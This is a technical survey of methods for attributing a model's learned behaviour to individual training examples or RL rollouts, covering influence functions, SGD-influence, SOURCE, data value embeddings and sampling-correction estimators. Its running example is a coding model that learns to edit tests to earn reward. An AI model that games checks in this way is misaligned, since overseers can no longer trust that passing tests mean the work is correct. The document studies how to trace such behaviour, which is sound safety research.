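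*MAME* calls the surrogate "slightly biased", but the size of the bias depends on the behavior. Suppose that a model edits a test in two actions, first opening the test file and then changing the expected result. Each action has a probability of 10% and its own parameter, and the reward is 1 only if both occur. The expected reward is the product of the two probabilities. Its second derivative with respect to either parameter alone is $0.1\times 0.09\times 0.8 = 0.0072$, which the surrogate gets right. The mixed derivative is $0.09\times 0.09 = 0.0081$. It measures how much faster the model learns to open the file when it has become more likely to change the result afterwards. This derivative lies entirely in $\mathcal{H}_{12}$, so the surrogate gives zero for it. If an earlier rollout has raised both parameters equally, the surrogate captures only 47% of the resulting change in the next expected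 update.

The problem nearly disappears toward the end of learning. When both probabilities are 99%, the mixed derivative is about 1% of the size of the other. This is consistent with a result that Rothfuss and colleagues cite in support of their method, which is that $\mathcal{H}_{12}$ vanishes near a local optimum under certain conditions. But the early phase matters most for attribution, because a single rewarded rollout can still change which behavior the model learns.

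## 2019 to 2024: following one example through later optimizer steps on fixed data

Researchers in meta-learning differentiated through only a handful of updates, and most of their difficulties came from sampling. Researchers in training-data attribution used fixed datasets, so there was no sampling effect, but they had to follow the influence of one example through thousands of optimizer steps. The recursion they derived gives the optimization effect.

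### Influence functions and unfinished training

The standard tool in 2019 was the *influence function*, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had brought from statistics to deep learning two years earlier. It describes the end of training. Suppose the optimizer has reached $\theta^\star$, the only minimum of the average loss over $N$ examples. The gradient there is zero. Removing an example $z$ takes away its share of the gradient, $\nabla\ell(z;\theta^\star)/N$, and the minimum moves to a point where the rest balances again. If $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss, the move is approximately

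$$\theta^\star_{-z} - \theta^\star \approx \frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta^\star).$$

No training step appears in this formula, so computing it requires only the final model. But the formula holds only if the loss has a single minimum and the optimizer reached it. Neural networks rarely meet either condition, and developers often stop training early to avoid overfitting. The eigenvalues of a network's Hessian, which are the curvatures of the loss along particular directions, can also be zero or negative. The inverse may then not exist or may not describe a minimum. To address this, Koh and Liang suggested *damping*, which adds a positive constant to the diagonal of $H$.

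The formula also ignores the order of training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song et al., 2024) points out that two copies of an example get identical scores even if one was in the first batch and the other in the last. Training in stages makes this worse. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin et al., 2024) considers a model trained on one dataset and then on another. An influence function has to pool the two datasets and treat the final model as optimal for both, although the second stage may have undone much of what the model learned in the first. On-policy training is an extreme case, since every round has its own dataset.

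### SGD-influence

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, defined influence by the training run instead of the minimum. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the plain optimizer that steps against the gradient of a small batch:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{z\in\mathcal{B}_k}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_k),$$

where $\eta_k$ is the step size and $\mathcal{B}_k$ a batch of $B$ examples. Now imagine a second run with the same starting parameters and the same batches in the same order, but without the term for one example $z^\star$. The difference between the two runs' parameters is the *SGD-influence* of $z^\star$. It exists after every step, whether or not training has converged.

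Let $\delta_k$ be this difference before step $k$, and suppose that $z^\star$ occurs only in step $s$. Until then the runs are identical. The second run then misses one push:

$$\delta_{s+1} = \frac{\eta_s}{B}\,\nabla\ell(z^\star;\theta_s).$$

After that, both runs use the same batches but compute the gradients at slightly different parameters. With $H_k$ as the Hessian of the loss on batch $k$, the gradients differ by about $H_k\delta_k$, so

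$$\delta_{k+1} \approx (I-\eta_k H_k)\,\delta_k .$$

Applying this step by step to the end of training gives

$$\delta_T \approx (I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\frac{\eta_s}{B}\,\nabla\ell(z^\star;\theta_s).$$

This is the recursion for $v_k$ in a chain of REINFORCE steps, with a general loss in place of the reward-weighted log-probabilities. The sign is reversed because the example's weight decreases here instead of increasing.

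The effect of the long product depends on curvature. With a step size of 0.1, a shift along a direction of curvature 1 shrinks by 10% per step, leaving 0.5% after 50 steps. With curvature 0.01, 95% remains after 50 steps, and with curvature −0.5, the shift grows more than elevenfold. The lasting influence of an early example therefore lies mostly in directions where the later loss is flat or curves downward.

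### One backward pass for all examples

Running this recursion forward for every example would cost about as much as retraining without each one. Hara and colleagues run it backward instead. If $f$ is the attribution target, removing $z^\star$ changes it by about $\nabla f(\theta_T)\cdot\delta_T$. In this expression, the matrices can act on $\nabla f(\theta_T)$ instead of on the example's gradient:

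$$u_T = \nabla f(\theta_T), \qquad u_k = (I-\eta_k H_k)\,u_{k+1}.$$

The vector $u_k$ is the *adjoint vector*, which gives the target's sensitivity to the parameters at step $k$. An example in batch $k$ then gets the score

$$\frac{\eta_k}{B}\;u_{k+1}\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta_k).$$

If the example occurs in several epochs (passes over the dataset), its total score is the sum of its scores from each epoch. Each backward step takes one Hessian-vector product, plus a dot product for each example in the batch. A single backward pass scores the whole training set for one target, and each additional target requires another pass. The compute for a pass grows with the number of steps and the batch size, as it does for training.

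Storage is the obstacle because the backward pass needs the parameters from every step. *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions* (Suzuki, Kobayashi and Narihira, 2021) gives figures for a small image classifier whose parameters take up 1.236 MB. Saving them at every step of a 20-epoch run on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, takes 38.64 GB at 1,563 steps per epoch. At four bytes per parameter, a model with a billion parameters would need about 38 TB for the 9,600 steps of Liu and colleagues' toxicity experiment.

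Hara and colleagues proposed retracing only the last epoch, which cuts storage to 1.932 GB in this example. Suzuki and colleagues kept only the final parameters and used them in place of the true ones at every step. Removing the examples that either method marked as harmful improved accuracy by similar amounts. But neither method can attribute a final behavior to an early event. In on-policy training, each rollout occurs in only one round, so a pass that stops before reaching that round gives the rollout no score.

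### How well it predicted removals

Hara and colleagues tested the full method on problems small enough that they could retrain the model without each example in turn. They drew 200 training examples from each of three datasets (census records, newsgroup posts and MNIST digits), trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on them, and repeated the experiment for 100 random draws. They compared the predicted and true orders using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when the orders are identical.

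| Dataset | Logistic regression: SGD-influence | Logistic regression: influence function | Network: SGD-influence | Network: influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| MNIST digits | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

SGD-influence was better in every case, but the results for the network are modest. The cause must be the approximation in the recursion, which treats each batch's gradient as linear in the shift. Noise can't be the cause because both runs used the same starting parameters and batch order, and the target can't be because Hara and colleagues compared the scores with a linear function of the true parameter change. For the network, the approximation was already inaccurate after 100 steps. On the newsgroup posts, only about eight of the 20 examples with the highest and lowest estimated scores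 were among the true 20.

Hara and colleagues also used the scores to clean data. They trained convolutional networks for 20 epochs on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 (small color photographs), removed the examples with the most harmful scores, and retrained. With 100 examples removed, the test error fell in 25 of 30 repetitions on MNIST and in 26 of 30 on CIFAR-10. The last-epoch shortcut did about as well as the full pass, so they concluded that one epoch is enough in practice. But their main test removed the examples only from the last epoch, the same period the shortcut covers.

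### What the error bounds guarantee

For a loss that is not convex, Hara and colleagues proved that with a step size of $\gamma/\sqrt{T}$ the error in the predicted parameter change is at most

$$\frac{e^{O(\gamma\Lambda\sqrt{T})}\,\gamma^2\,T\,G^2 L}{\Lambda}.$$

Here $G$ limits the size of the gradients, $\Lambda$ limits the curvature, and $L$ limits how fast the Hessian changes as the parameters move. If the loss is quadratic, $L$ is zero and the recursion is exact. Otherwise the bound soon becomes useless. With $\gamma\Lambda = 1$ and 10,000 steps, its exponent is on the order of 100.

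Wang and colleagues call this bound "very loose" and derive one that does not grow with the number of steps:

$$\tfrac{32}{3}\,G^2C^3L\,e^{C\Lambda}.$$

They assume a step size of $C/\sqrt{Tt}$ at step $t$ and a curvature that falls at least as fast as $\Lambda/\sqrt{t}$. The step sizes over a whole run then add up to at most $2C$, so a longer run takes smaller steps but has the same limit on their total.

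Even this bound doesn't show that the estimate is more accurate than predicting no effect. As $T$ grows, the true effect of one example shrinks toward zero while the bound stays the same. The bound is loose because the proof allows for every update moving the runs with and without the example in opposite directions. The runs initially differ only by that example's contribution to an update. If the curvature assumption also holds between the two runs, the gap stays within a constant multiple of that contribution, and the error is proportional to the contribution's square. This is a much better guarantee for single removals, but it depends on falling curvature, which a developer would have to check for each run.

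### SOURCE: a formula for each segment of training

Bae and colleagues developed SOURCE, a method that needs only a few saved copies of the parameters, called *checkpoints*. It estimates an example's average effect over random batch orders, with the starting parameters fixed, rather than its effect in one run. They divided training into segments. Within each segment, they treated the step size $\bar\eta$, the average Hessian $\bar H$ and each example's average gradient $\bar g$ as constant, and assumed that the random variation at different steps was independent.

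Over a segment of $K$ steps, the product of $K$ different matrices becomes a power of one matrix, and for small steps that power is close to an exponential:

$$(I-\bar\eta\bar H)^K \approx e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}.$$

Exponentiating a matrix keeps its eigenvectors and exponentiates its eigenvalues. Here each eigenvalue has the form $-\bar\eta K\sigma$, so a shift that enters the segment along a direction of curvature $\sigma$ is multiplied by $e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma}$ by the end of the segment.

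An example also has an effect within the segment in which it occurs. It is equally likely to appear at any step, so the average effect of removing it is a geometric series:

$$\frac{\bar\eta}{N}\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(I-\bar\eta\bar H)^j\,\bar g \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\big(I-e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}\big)\bar H^{-1}\bar g .$$

To get the effect on the final model, SOURCE multiplies this result by the exponential for each later segment, then adds up the products for all segments in which the example was available.

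Along a direction of curvature $\sigma$, the segment formula replaces the influence function's $1/\sigma$ with $(1-e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma})/\sigma$. The factor in parentheses accounts for unfinished training. The following values are for a step size of 0.1 and 100 steps.

| | Curvature 0.01 | Curvature 0.1 | Curvature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an earlier shift that remains | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
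| Segment formula | 9.5 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| Influence function without damping | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Influence function with damping 0.1 | 9.1 | 5.0 | 0.9 |

Where the curvature is 1, training has effectively converged and the two formulas agree. Where it is 0.01, the optimizer has gone only a tenth of the way to the new minimum, and the undamped influence function overstates the effect about tenfold. Damping largely corrects this, as the last row shows. Researchers had previously tuned the amount of damping by hand, but Bae and colleagues derive the right amount from the training run, as $1/(\bar\eta K)$. A damped influence function is thus approximately SOURCE with a single segment.

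### EK-FAC and the cost of SOURCE

The formula still contains the inverse and the exponential of a huge matrix, $\bar H$. Bae and colleagues approximate it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), an existing method from optimization. EK-FAC keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but drops the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. For common losses, the approximate matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the exponentials cannot grow without bound.

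EK-FAC then treats each layer separately. The gradient of a layer's weights is the product of the signal entering the layer and the error signal coming back from its outputs. If these two signals are independent, two small matrices can replace the layer's block of the Hessian. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has $10^{12}$ entries, while the two small matrices have a million each. Because the signals are not really independent, EK-FAC measures the eigenvalues again from data. A program can then compute the inverse and the exponential by changing only the eigenvalues.

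In their experiments with SOURCE, Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints instead of one copy of the parameters per step. This takes about six times as much computation as an influence function with the same approximation. A variant that averages the parameters within each segment takes two or three times as much as the influence function. They applied SOURCE to models of up to 120 million parameters, and knew of no exact unrolling on a model with more than about 300,000 parameters.

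### Results for unconverged and staged training

On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, Bae and colleagues retrained on 100 random halves of the training data to compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Comparison with two rival methods, TracIn and HYDRA, shows how much the long product matters. TracIn adds up dot products between the gradients of the example and of the target at several checkpoints. The fast version of HYDRA uses the parameters from every step but sets every Hessian to zero, which makes each factor in the product the identity.

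| Method | LDS, one trained model | LDS, scores averaged over ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| SOURCE with averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| HYDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |

HYDRA uses far more information about the run than SOURCE but scores much lower. SOURCE's rough estimate of the curvature at six points evidently helped more than HYDRA's exact record of the path, which leaves out curvature.

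These models had trained for 20 epochs and were close to convergence, where influence functions should do well. To test unfinished training, Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the labels or target values in two datasets and stopped training after three epochs. Influence functions now did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE remained the best. The same happened with linear models, which have convex losses, so the shape of a neural network's loss cannot explain the result. With linear models, SOURCE's advantage over influence functions was largest after a few epochs and shrank as training continued.

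Their test of staged training is the closest to the on-policy question, because the data changes during the run. They trained a network on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, and then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. In a second experiment, they trained first on cartoons, photographs and sketches, and then on paintings. The task was to predict how removing first-stage examples would change the final model's behavior on test images like those in the second stage. SOURCE used two segments, so a single exponential accounted for how the whole second stage changed a first-stage example's effect. It was again the most accurate method, and its scores from a single model typically beat the other methods' scores averaged over ten models.

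The weak point is the assumption of constant averages. Bae and colleagues warn that gradients and Hessians may change drastically while a large transformer trains, which would require more segments and therefore more computation. Each new round of rollouts in on-policy training can cause similar changes.

### A stored vector for each training example

With SGD-influence, a program has to know the target before it starts the backward pass. Wang and colleagues wanted to answer questions about any target at once, so they computed the part of the formula that does not depend on it. For an example $z^\star$ in step $s$, this *data value embedding* is

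$$e_s(z^\star) = \eta_s\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\nabla\ell(z^\star;\theta_s).$$

(They sum over the batch instead of averaging, so there is no $1/B$.) The predicted effect on any target is the dot product of this vector with the target's gradient.

To compute the embeddings, Wang and colleagues replace each Hessian by a sum over the examples in the batch, in which each example contributes the outer product of its gradient with itself. The long product then turns into a recursion that starts at the last step:

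$$e_s(z^\star) = \eta_s\,g^\star - \eta_s\sum_{t=s+1}^{T-1}\;\sum_{z\in\mathcal{B}_t}\big(g_z\cdot g^\star\big)\,e_t(z),$$

where $g^\star$ is the gradient of $z^\star$ at step $s$ and $g_z$ the gradient of a later example at its own step. An example starts with its own push on the parameters and loses some of it to every later example with a similar gradient. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a text about quantum computing. If many similar texts follow, the model would have learned the same content without the first one, so its influence fades. If it is one of the few on the subject, its influence lasts.

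Storing one number per parameter for every example would be impossible, so the method compresses the gradients with random projections. For Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of a large text collection, the stored vectors took 171 GB. After training, the method computed embeddings for 668 examples per second, compared with 42 for LoGRA, an efficient implementation of influence functions.

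Wang and colleagues' only check of the scores against retraining used a tenth of MNIST, with the batch order fixed. For a small convolutional network trained for ten epochs, the scores' rank correlation with the true effects of removing each of 100 examples was 0.82 for removal from the last epoch and 0.68 for removal from all ten. They trained these networks with plain SGD. They trained the language models with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using past gradients, but computed the embeddings with the formula for SGD.

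On the language model, examples from about the first 2,000 steps had high influence scores, those from a long middle stretch had low scores, and the scores then rose steadily toward the end of training. Wang and colleagues attribute the early peak to large gradients at the start of training, and the later rise to later examples having fewer steps left in which their influence could fade. But they divided the scores by the learning rate, which was still rising from near zero during the first 2,000 steps, so the scores overstate the raw effect of the earliest examples.

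They then chose batches by how well their gradients matched those of a validation set. Choosing batches this way only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from doing so throughout training. This supports the three phases, but it measures the value of choosing data at a given time rather than the effect of removing an example.

### Later methods and the order of the data

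More accurate methods have since replaced these. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASTRA, which starts from the EK-FAC estimate and corrects it over a few hundred iterations. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with scores averaged over several trained models, ASTRA raised the LDS of influence functions from 0.25 to 0.6. It also improved SOURCE in most settings. MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, computes the whole product exactly. The ASTRA paper groups SGD-influence, HYDRA, SOURCE, data value embeddings and MAGIC as one family of methods that differ only in their approximations.

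All of them also require that the parameters do not affect which examples arrive later. For SGD-influence and the embeddings, the later batches are the same in both runs. SOURCE averages over random batches, but the probability of each batch does not depend on the parameters. In Rege's formula, $Q_0'(c)$ is therefore zero for every continuation $c$, so the sampling effect vanishes.

The assumption of fixed data can fail even without reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues used gradients to choose batches, so the current model influenced which data it trained on next. Removing one example from such a run could change the later batches, and their recursion would not account for that change.

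In on-policy training, the omission can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the coding model earns a reward for editing a test, and many rewarded edits follow. The embedding recursion subtracts from the first edit's influence for each later similar edit. This makes sense if the model would have learned the behavior anyway, but some of those later edits occurred only because the first reward made them more likely. The same omission made a growing effect appear to fade in the two-armed bandit.

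## 2020 to 2022: the bias and variance of the sampling correction

Fixed-data methods follow an example through thousands of steps but leave out the sampling effect. The correction that Al-Shedivat and colleagues derived in 2017 adds this effect, but noise in the result can hide it. In 2021 and 2022, several groups worked out how the noise grows and how much accuracy a less noisy version loses.

### Why larger batches make it noisier

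The correction multiplies the final outcome by the summed scores of every rollout in every earlier batch. If the outcome were the same in every run, the sampling effect would be zero, and so would the average estimate, because scores average to zero. But in any single run, the scores sum to a random number, and the estimate is that number times the outcome. This number tends to be farther from zero when the sum includes more rollouts. In the toxicity experiment with RL-IF, the correction for a first-round completion would sum the scores of about 19,000 later completions.

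Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) call this growth counterintuitive in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*. An ordinary policy gradient averages over the rollouts in a batch, so a larger batch makes it less noisy. The correction instead sums over the rollouts, because each one affects the updated policy and therefore its return. Averaging over more training runs still reduces the noise, but larger batches within each run increase it.

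Tang (2021), in *Biased Gradient Estimate with Drastic Variance Reduction for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, calculates the growth for a toy problem with no policy. The outcome is the average of $N$ numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1. The expected outcome is $\mu$, so its derivative with respect to $\mu$ is 1. The score of each number $X_i$ is $X_i-\mu$.

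Now set $\mu=1$ and write $X_i = 1+\varepsilon_i$, with $S$ as the sum of the $\varepsilon_i$. The unbiased estimate is the outcome times the summed scores:

$$\Big(1+\frac{S}{N}\Big)S = S + \frac{S^2}{N}.$$

The first term has mean zero and variance $N$. The second has mean 1, which is the true value, and variance 2. The two are uncorrelated, so the total variance is $N+2$. (Tang's appendix misprints the 2 as $2/N$.) With 64 numbers, the variance is 66, so the standard deviation is about 8 times the true value.

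Subtracting the exact mean outcome as a baseline removes the first term. The remaining variance stays at 2 however large the batch is. $S^2/N$ expands into products of pairs. The $N$ products of a number with itself contribute all of the signal, and their variance is $2/N$. The other $N(N-1)$ products pair the score of one number with the contribution of another. These average to zero because the numbers are independent, but at $N=64$ they account for 1.97 of the variance of 2.

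The *linearized score-function estimator*, Tang's proposal, drops those cross products. In the toy problem it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i X_i\,(X_i-\mu) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\big(\varepsilon_i+\varepsilon_i^2\big),$$

which has a mean of 1 and a variance of $3/N$.

| Estimator | Variance | $N=64$ | $N=1{,}024$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | $N+2$ | 66 | 1,026 |
| Unbiased, with the exact mean subtracted | 2 | 2 | 2 |
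| Linearized | $3/N$ | 0.047 | 0.003 |

At $N=64$, a researcher would have to average about 1,400 independent unbiased estimates to match the precision of one linearized estimate. (The pathwise estimator, where it applies, would return exactly 1 every time.)

### The linearized estimator for a policy update

In reinforcement learning, the numbers become rollouts and the outcome becomes the return after an update. Let $g_i = R(\tau_i)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ be the contribution of rollout $\tau_i$ to a REINFORCE step, so that $\theta' = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i g_i$, and let $V(\theta')$ be the expected return of the updated policy. The unbiased correction is

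$$V(\theta')\sum_{i=1}^N\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i).$$

Tang replaces $V(\theta')$ by its tangent line around $\bar\theta$, the parameters that an average update would give:

$$V(\theta') \approx V(\bar\theta) + \nabla V(\bar\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\bar\theta).$$

Multiplied by the summed scores, the constant $V(\bar\theta)$ contributes only noise, so Tang removes it. The linear part is a sum over pairs of rollouts, as in the toy problem, and Tang keeps only the pairs in which both members are the same rollout. A program doesn't know $\bar\theta$, so the gradient at the actual $\theta'$ takes its place. The result is

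$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\big(\nabla V(\theta')\cdot g_i\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i).$$

For the test-editing model, the unbiased form multiplies the scores of all 64 attempts in a round by the same final edit probability. The linearized form, which RL-IF later used, multiplies each attempt's score by how much that attempt's contribution to the update changed the probability. This requires the gradient of the outcome with respect to the updated parameters, which a backward pass through training already computes.

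Two of the steps introduce bias, because the tangent line ignores the curvature of the outcome and the gradient at $\theta'$ is correlated with the batch that produced $\theta'$. Tang proves that the bias is at most of order $1/\sqrt N$ and that the part of the variance due to the batch is of order $1/N$. However large the batch, the choice of tasks and the rollouts that measure the final return still add variance.

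The first toy problem has a linear outcome and therefore no bias. Tang also tested a quadratic outcome, $-(\bar X-1)^2$, where $\bar X$ is the average of $N$ draws from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$. The bias is then $-2\theta/N$, which shrinks faster than the general bound guarantees. With few draws, the unbiased estimator had the lower mean squared error. As $N$ grew, its error rose while the linearized estimator's error fell.

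In the same comparison on simulated robots, with 20 rollouts per task and one update, the linearized estimator did better on every task. Tang also compares convergence speed with an earlier analysis of the unbiased estimator. The unbiased estimator would need a learning rate that falls as $1/N^4$, and correspondingly more iterations, to reach a final error that shrinks as $1/N$.

Tang found another difference in the code that Rothfuss and colleagues had used to compare methods in 2018. Its version of E-MAML divides the sampling correction by the batch size, so with 20 rollouts per task the correction has 5% of its proper weight. The E-MAML they tested was therefore nearly the same as MAML, which may be enough to explain why the two methods scored similarly. Rothfuss and colleagues had attributed the similar scores to how E-MAML assigns credit. Tang removed the division before testing the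 unbiased estimator.

### Whether the expected Hessian belongs in the derivative

DiCE, ProMP and several later methods aimed to estimate the Hessian of the expected return. For a whole rollout, that Hessian is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\Big(\nabla^2\log\pi_\theta(\tau) + \nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau)^\top\Big)\Big].$$

Vuorio and colleagues argue that the second term does not belong in a meta-gradient. A learner cannot take the expected step, because that would require averaging over all possible rollouts. It takes a step computed from one batch, and the derivative of that step, with the batch fixed, contains only the first term. Ordinary automatic differentiation computes this derivative correctly. The separate sampling correction accounts for how the parameters influence the batch. They conclude that an estimate of the expected Hessian adds bias except in special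 cases, such as an environment with no rewards.

They tested this on bandits with 30 arms. A learner makes 29 REINFORCE updates, each from ten pulls, and the meta-gradient tunes two learning rates, one for the first eight updates and one for the rest. Starting from nine pairs of learning rates, they followed four estimators:

- *Finite differences* changes a learning rate slightly, reruns the training and compares the returns. It is unbiased and settled at a local optimum.
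- The naive gradient, which omits the sampling correction, moved away from that optimum.
- The gradient with the full correction settled at the same optimum as finite differences, along an almost identical learning curve.
- The DiCE gradient also moved away from the optimum.

Tang agrees that these estimators are biased, but shows that the disputed term is useful, because multiplying it by $\alpha\nabla V(\theta')$ and averaging over the batch gives exactly the linearized sampling correction. Researchers who thought they were computing an unbiased derivative were therefore computing a biased one with low variance, which Tang argues is why their methods worked.

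A calculation with the two-armed bandit from the 2017 to 2018 section shows how far the two positions are compatible. As before, the policy chooses arm one with probability 0.1, arm one gives a reward of 1 and arm two gives 0, the step size is 1, and the batch is one pull. This time the target is the probability of choosing arm one after the update, which is a curved function of the parameter.

| What the derivative includes | Average | Error |
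|---|---|---|
| Optimization effect only | 0.0963 | −10% |
| Optimization effect and linearized correction (same as DiCE) | 0.1100 | +3% |
| Optimization effect and full correction | 0.1067 | none |
| DiCE and full correction | 0.1203 | +13% |

Vuorio and colleagues are right that the extra Hessian term adds bias when the full correction is already present, because it then counts the sampling effect twice. When the correction is missing, the term approximates it and removes most of the error, so the claim that the term always adds bias is too strong. The term also doesn't need a large batch to be useful here. The linearized correction overstates the true one by 32% with a batch of one pull, but by only 3.5% with a batch of ten.

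DiCE likely failed in the 30-armed bandit, where the batch was also ten, because the sampled updates were too noisy. The tangent line is accurate only if the sampled update stays close to the average update. Most arms had an expected reward near zero, while the noise in each reward had a standard deviation of 2, so an update from ten pulls was mostly noise, and the errors could build up over 29 updates. Vuorio and colleagues did not test larger batches to check this explanation. Tang's own results also favor the unbiased form when the batch is small.

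For attribution, the sampled update is the right one to differentiate, because retraining without a rollout uses actual batches. A test that averages over many retrained models also averages over the randomness in those batches. The linearized estimator approximates that average, and the approximation is likely to be good when batches are large and individual steps are small.

### How many importance ratios to keep

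Tang, Kozuno and colleagues (2021) had already noticed part of this problem in *Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation*. A meta-gradient multiplies a Hessian by the gradient at the updated policy. Even if both estimates are unbiased, their product is generally biased, because the updated policy depends on the batch used to estimate the Hessian. They left that bias for later work and studied the Hessian estimate.

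"Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation" starts from *off-policy evaluation*, the estimation of one policy's return from rollouts that another policy sampled. Any such estimate is a function of the new policy's parameters, so a program can differentiate it twice to get a Hessian. Several earlier methods are special cases. DiCE keeps the full product of importance ratios, and the LVC surrogate of Rothfuss and colleagues keeps one ratio at a time.

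The methods in between come from expanding the return in powers of the change in policy. With $r_t$ as the importance ratio of action $t$ and $Q_t$ as the expected reward from that action onward under the old policy, the expansion up to second order is

$$V_{\text{new}} \approx V_{\text{old}} + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (r_t-1)\,Q_t\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t<t'}(r_t-1)(r_{t'}-1)\,Q_{t'}\Big].$$

When the two policies are the same, every ratio is 1 and both sums are zero, but their derivatives are not. The second derivative of the first sum gives the parts of the Hessian that LVC includes, and the second derivative of the second sum gives the part that LVC drops, including the link between the two actions of a test edit.

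On random problems with ten states and five actions, the first-order estimate was the most accurate with few samples, and the second-order estimate overtook it as the number of samples grew. On simulated locomotion, the second-order estimate was only marginally better. Tang, Kozuno and colleagues suggest that noise matters more than bias in those tasks. These results fit the general pattern that a biased estimate is preferable until there is enough data for a more complete one. They do not show which estimate is better for a rare behavior that requires several actions, where the dropped terms may account for most of the effect.

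### Why ordinary baselines fail

The baseline is usually a learned estimate of the return, called a value function. Subtracting it does not change the average of an ordinary policy gradient, because the estimate for a state does not depend on the action sampled there. The sampling correction, however, multiplies the scores of an early batch by a later return. If the value function was trained on that early batch, it depends on the same rollouts as the scores, and subtracting it changes the average of the correction.

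Suppose an early round of the coding model happens to contain several rewarded edits, and the value function learns from them to expect a higher return. Subtracting its prediction from the later return then removes part of the increase that the correction should attribute to those edits. Vuorio and colleagues confirmed the problem in a small grid world, using 62,500 sampled meta-gradients and finite differences as the reference. The value function reduced variance but introduced bias.

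A value function trained only on rollouts collected before the batch would be safe, because it cannot depend on that batch's scores. In a chain of many updates, each batch would need its own value function. As the Gaussian example shows, even a perfect baseline of this kind does not remove the noise from the cross products.

### Differentiating through part of the run

Many meta-gradient methods save memory by truncating the derivative, following only a short window of updates. Vuorio and colleagues found no earlier algorithm that combined truncation with a sampling correction. Each term in the correction depends on how earlier updates changed the policy, so truncation biases those terms too. Adding the correction can then increase the total error.

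They measured this by weighting the correction by $\lambda$, from 0 (no correction) to 1 (the full correction). They compared each estimate with a precise finite-difference meta-gradient at 25 points around the optimum of a bandit problem. Longer windows and larger values of $\lambda$ generally reduced the bias, but neither did so everywhere. At some starting points, giving more weight to a truncated correction increased the bias.

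Variance rose rapidly with both the window length and the correction weight $\lambda$. The only unbiased version, with full weight and all 79 updates, had a variance several orders of magnitude higher than that of a one-update window without correction. Part of this difference is due to scale, since the short, uncorrected gradient is about ten times smaller than the true one. For a given increase in variance, a longer window reduced the bias more than a larger $\lambda$ did. Nevertheless, when the truncated estimators were used to tune the learning rates over 200,000 steps, larger values of $\lambda$ led to better final settings, so an estimator can be more biased at some points and still lead to a better result.

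These experiments concern settings that affect every update, such as a learning rate, so even a short window gives some information about them. Truncation is more harmful for attribution because it leaves rollouts from before the window without a score. The last-epoch shortcut of Hara and colleagues has the same problem.

### Evolution strategies

*Evolution strategies* avoid differentiating through training. The experimenter adds random noise to the quantities of interest, runs the training with each noisy version, and averages the noise vectors weighted by the outcomes. For Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$, the estimate is

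$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\,F(\psi+\sigma\varepsilon)\big],$$

where $\psi$ stands for the original settings, $\varepsilon$ is a random vector drawn from a standard normal distribution and $F$ is the outcome of training. Each run collects its own rollouts, so the estimate includes the sampling effect without a correction. It also needs no stored updates. It is slightly biased, because it gives the derivative of a smoothed version of $F$.

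Evolution strategies are usually noisy, but their noise grows more slowly with the length of training than that of backpropagation. In Vuorio and colleagues' bandit experiment, the variance of the unbiased backpropagation gradient overtook that of evolution strategies as training lengthened, and was higher over the full run. The researchers expect the advantage of evolution strategies to grow for longer runs.

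The disadvantage is that the number of training runs needed grows with the number of quantities varied. Varying two learning rates takes few runs, but attribution would require one weight per rollout. For the toxicity experiment, that means 19,200 weights, each with a small effect on the outcome. With that many weights, the method has little advantage over removing groups of rollouts and retraining.

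Vuorio and colleagues then tried the estimators on a harder problem. An agent in a five-by-five room looks for one of two objects, which give rewards of 1 and −1 and swap values every 6,400 steps. A small neural network takes the agent's recent rewards as input and sets an *entropy coefficient*, which controls how strongly training encourages varied actions. The meta-gradient trains this network over windows of 8 to 64 updates.

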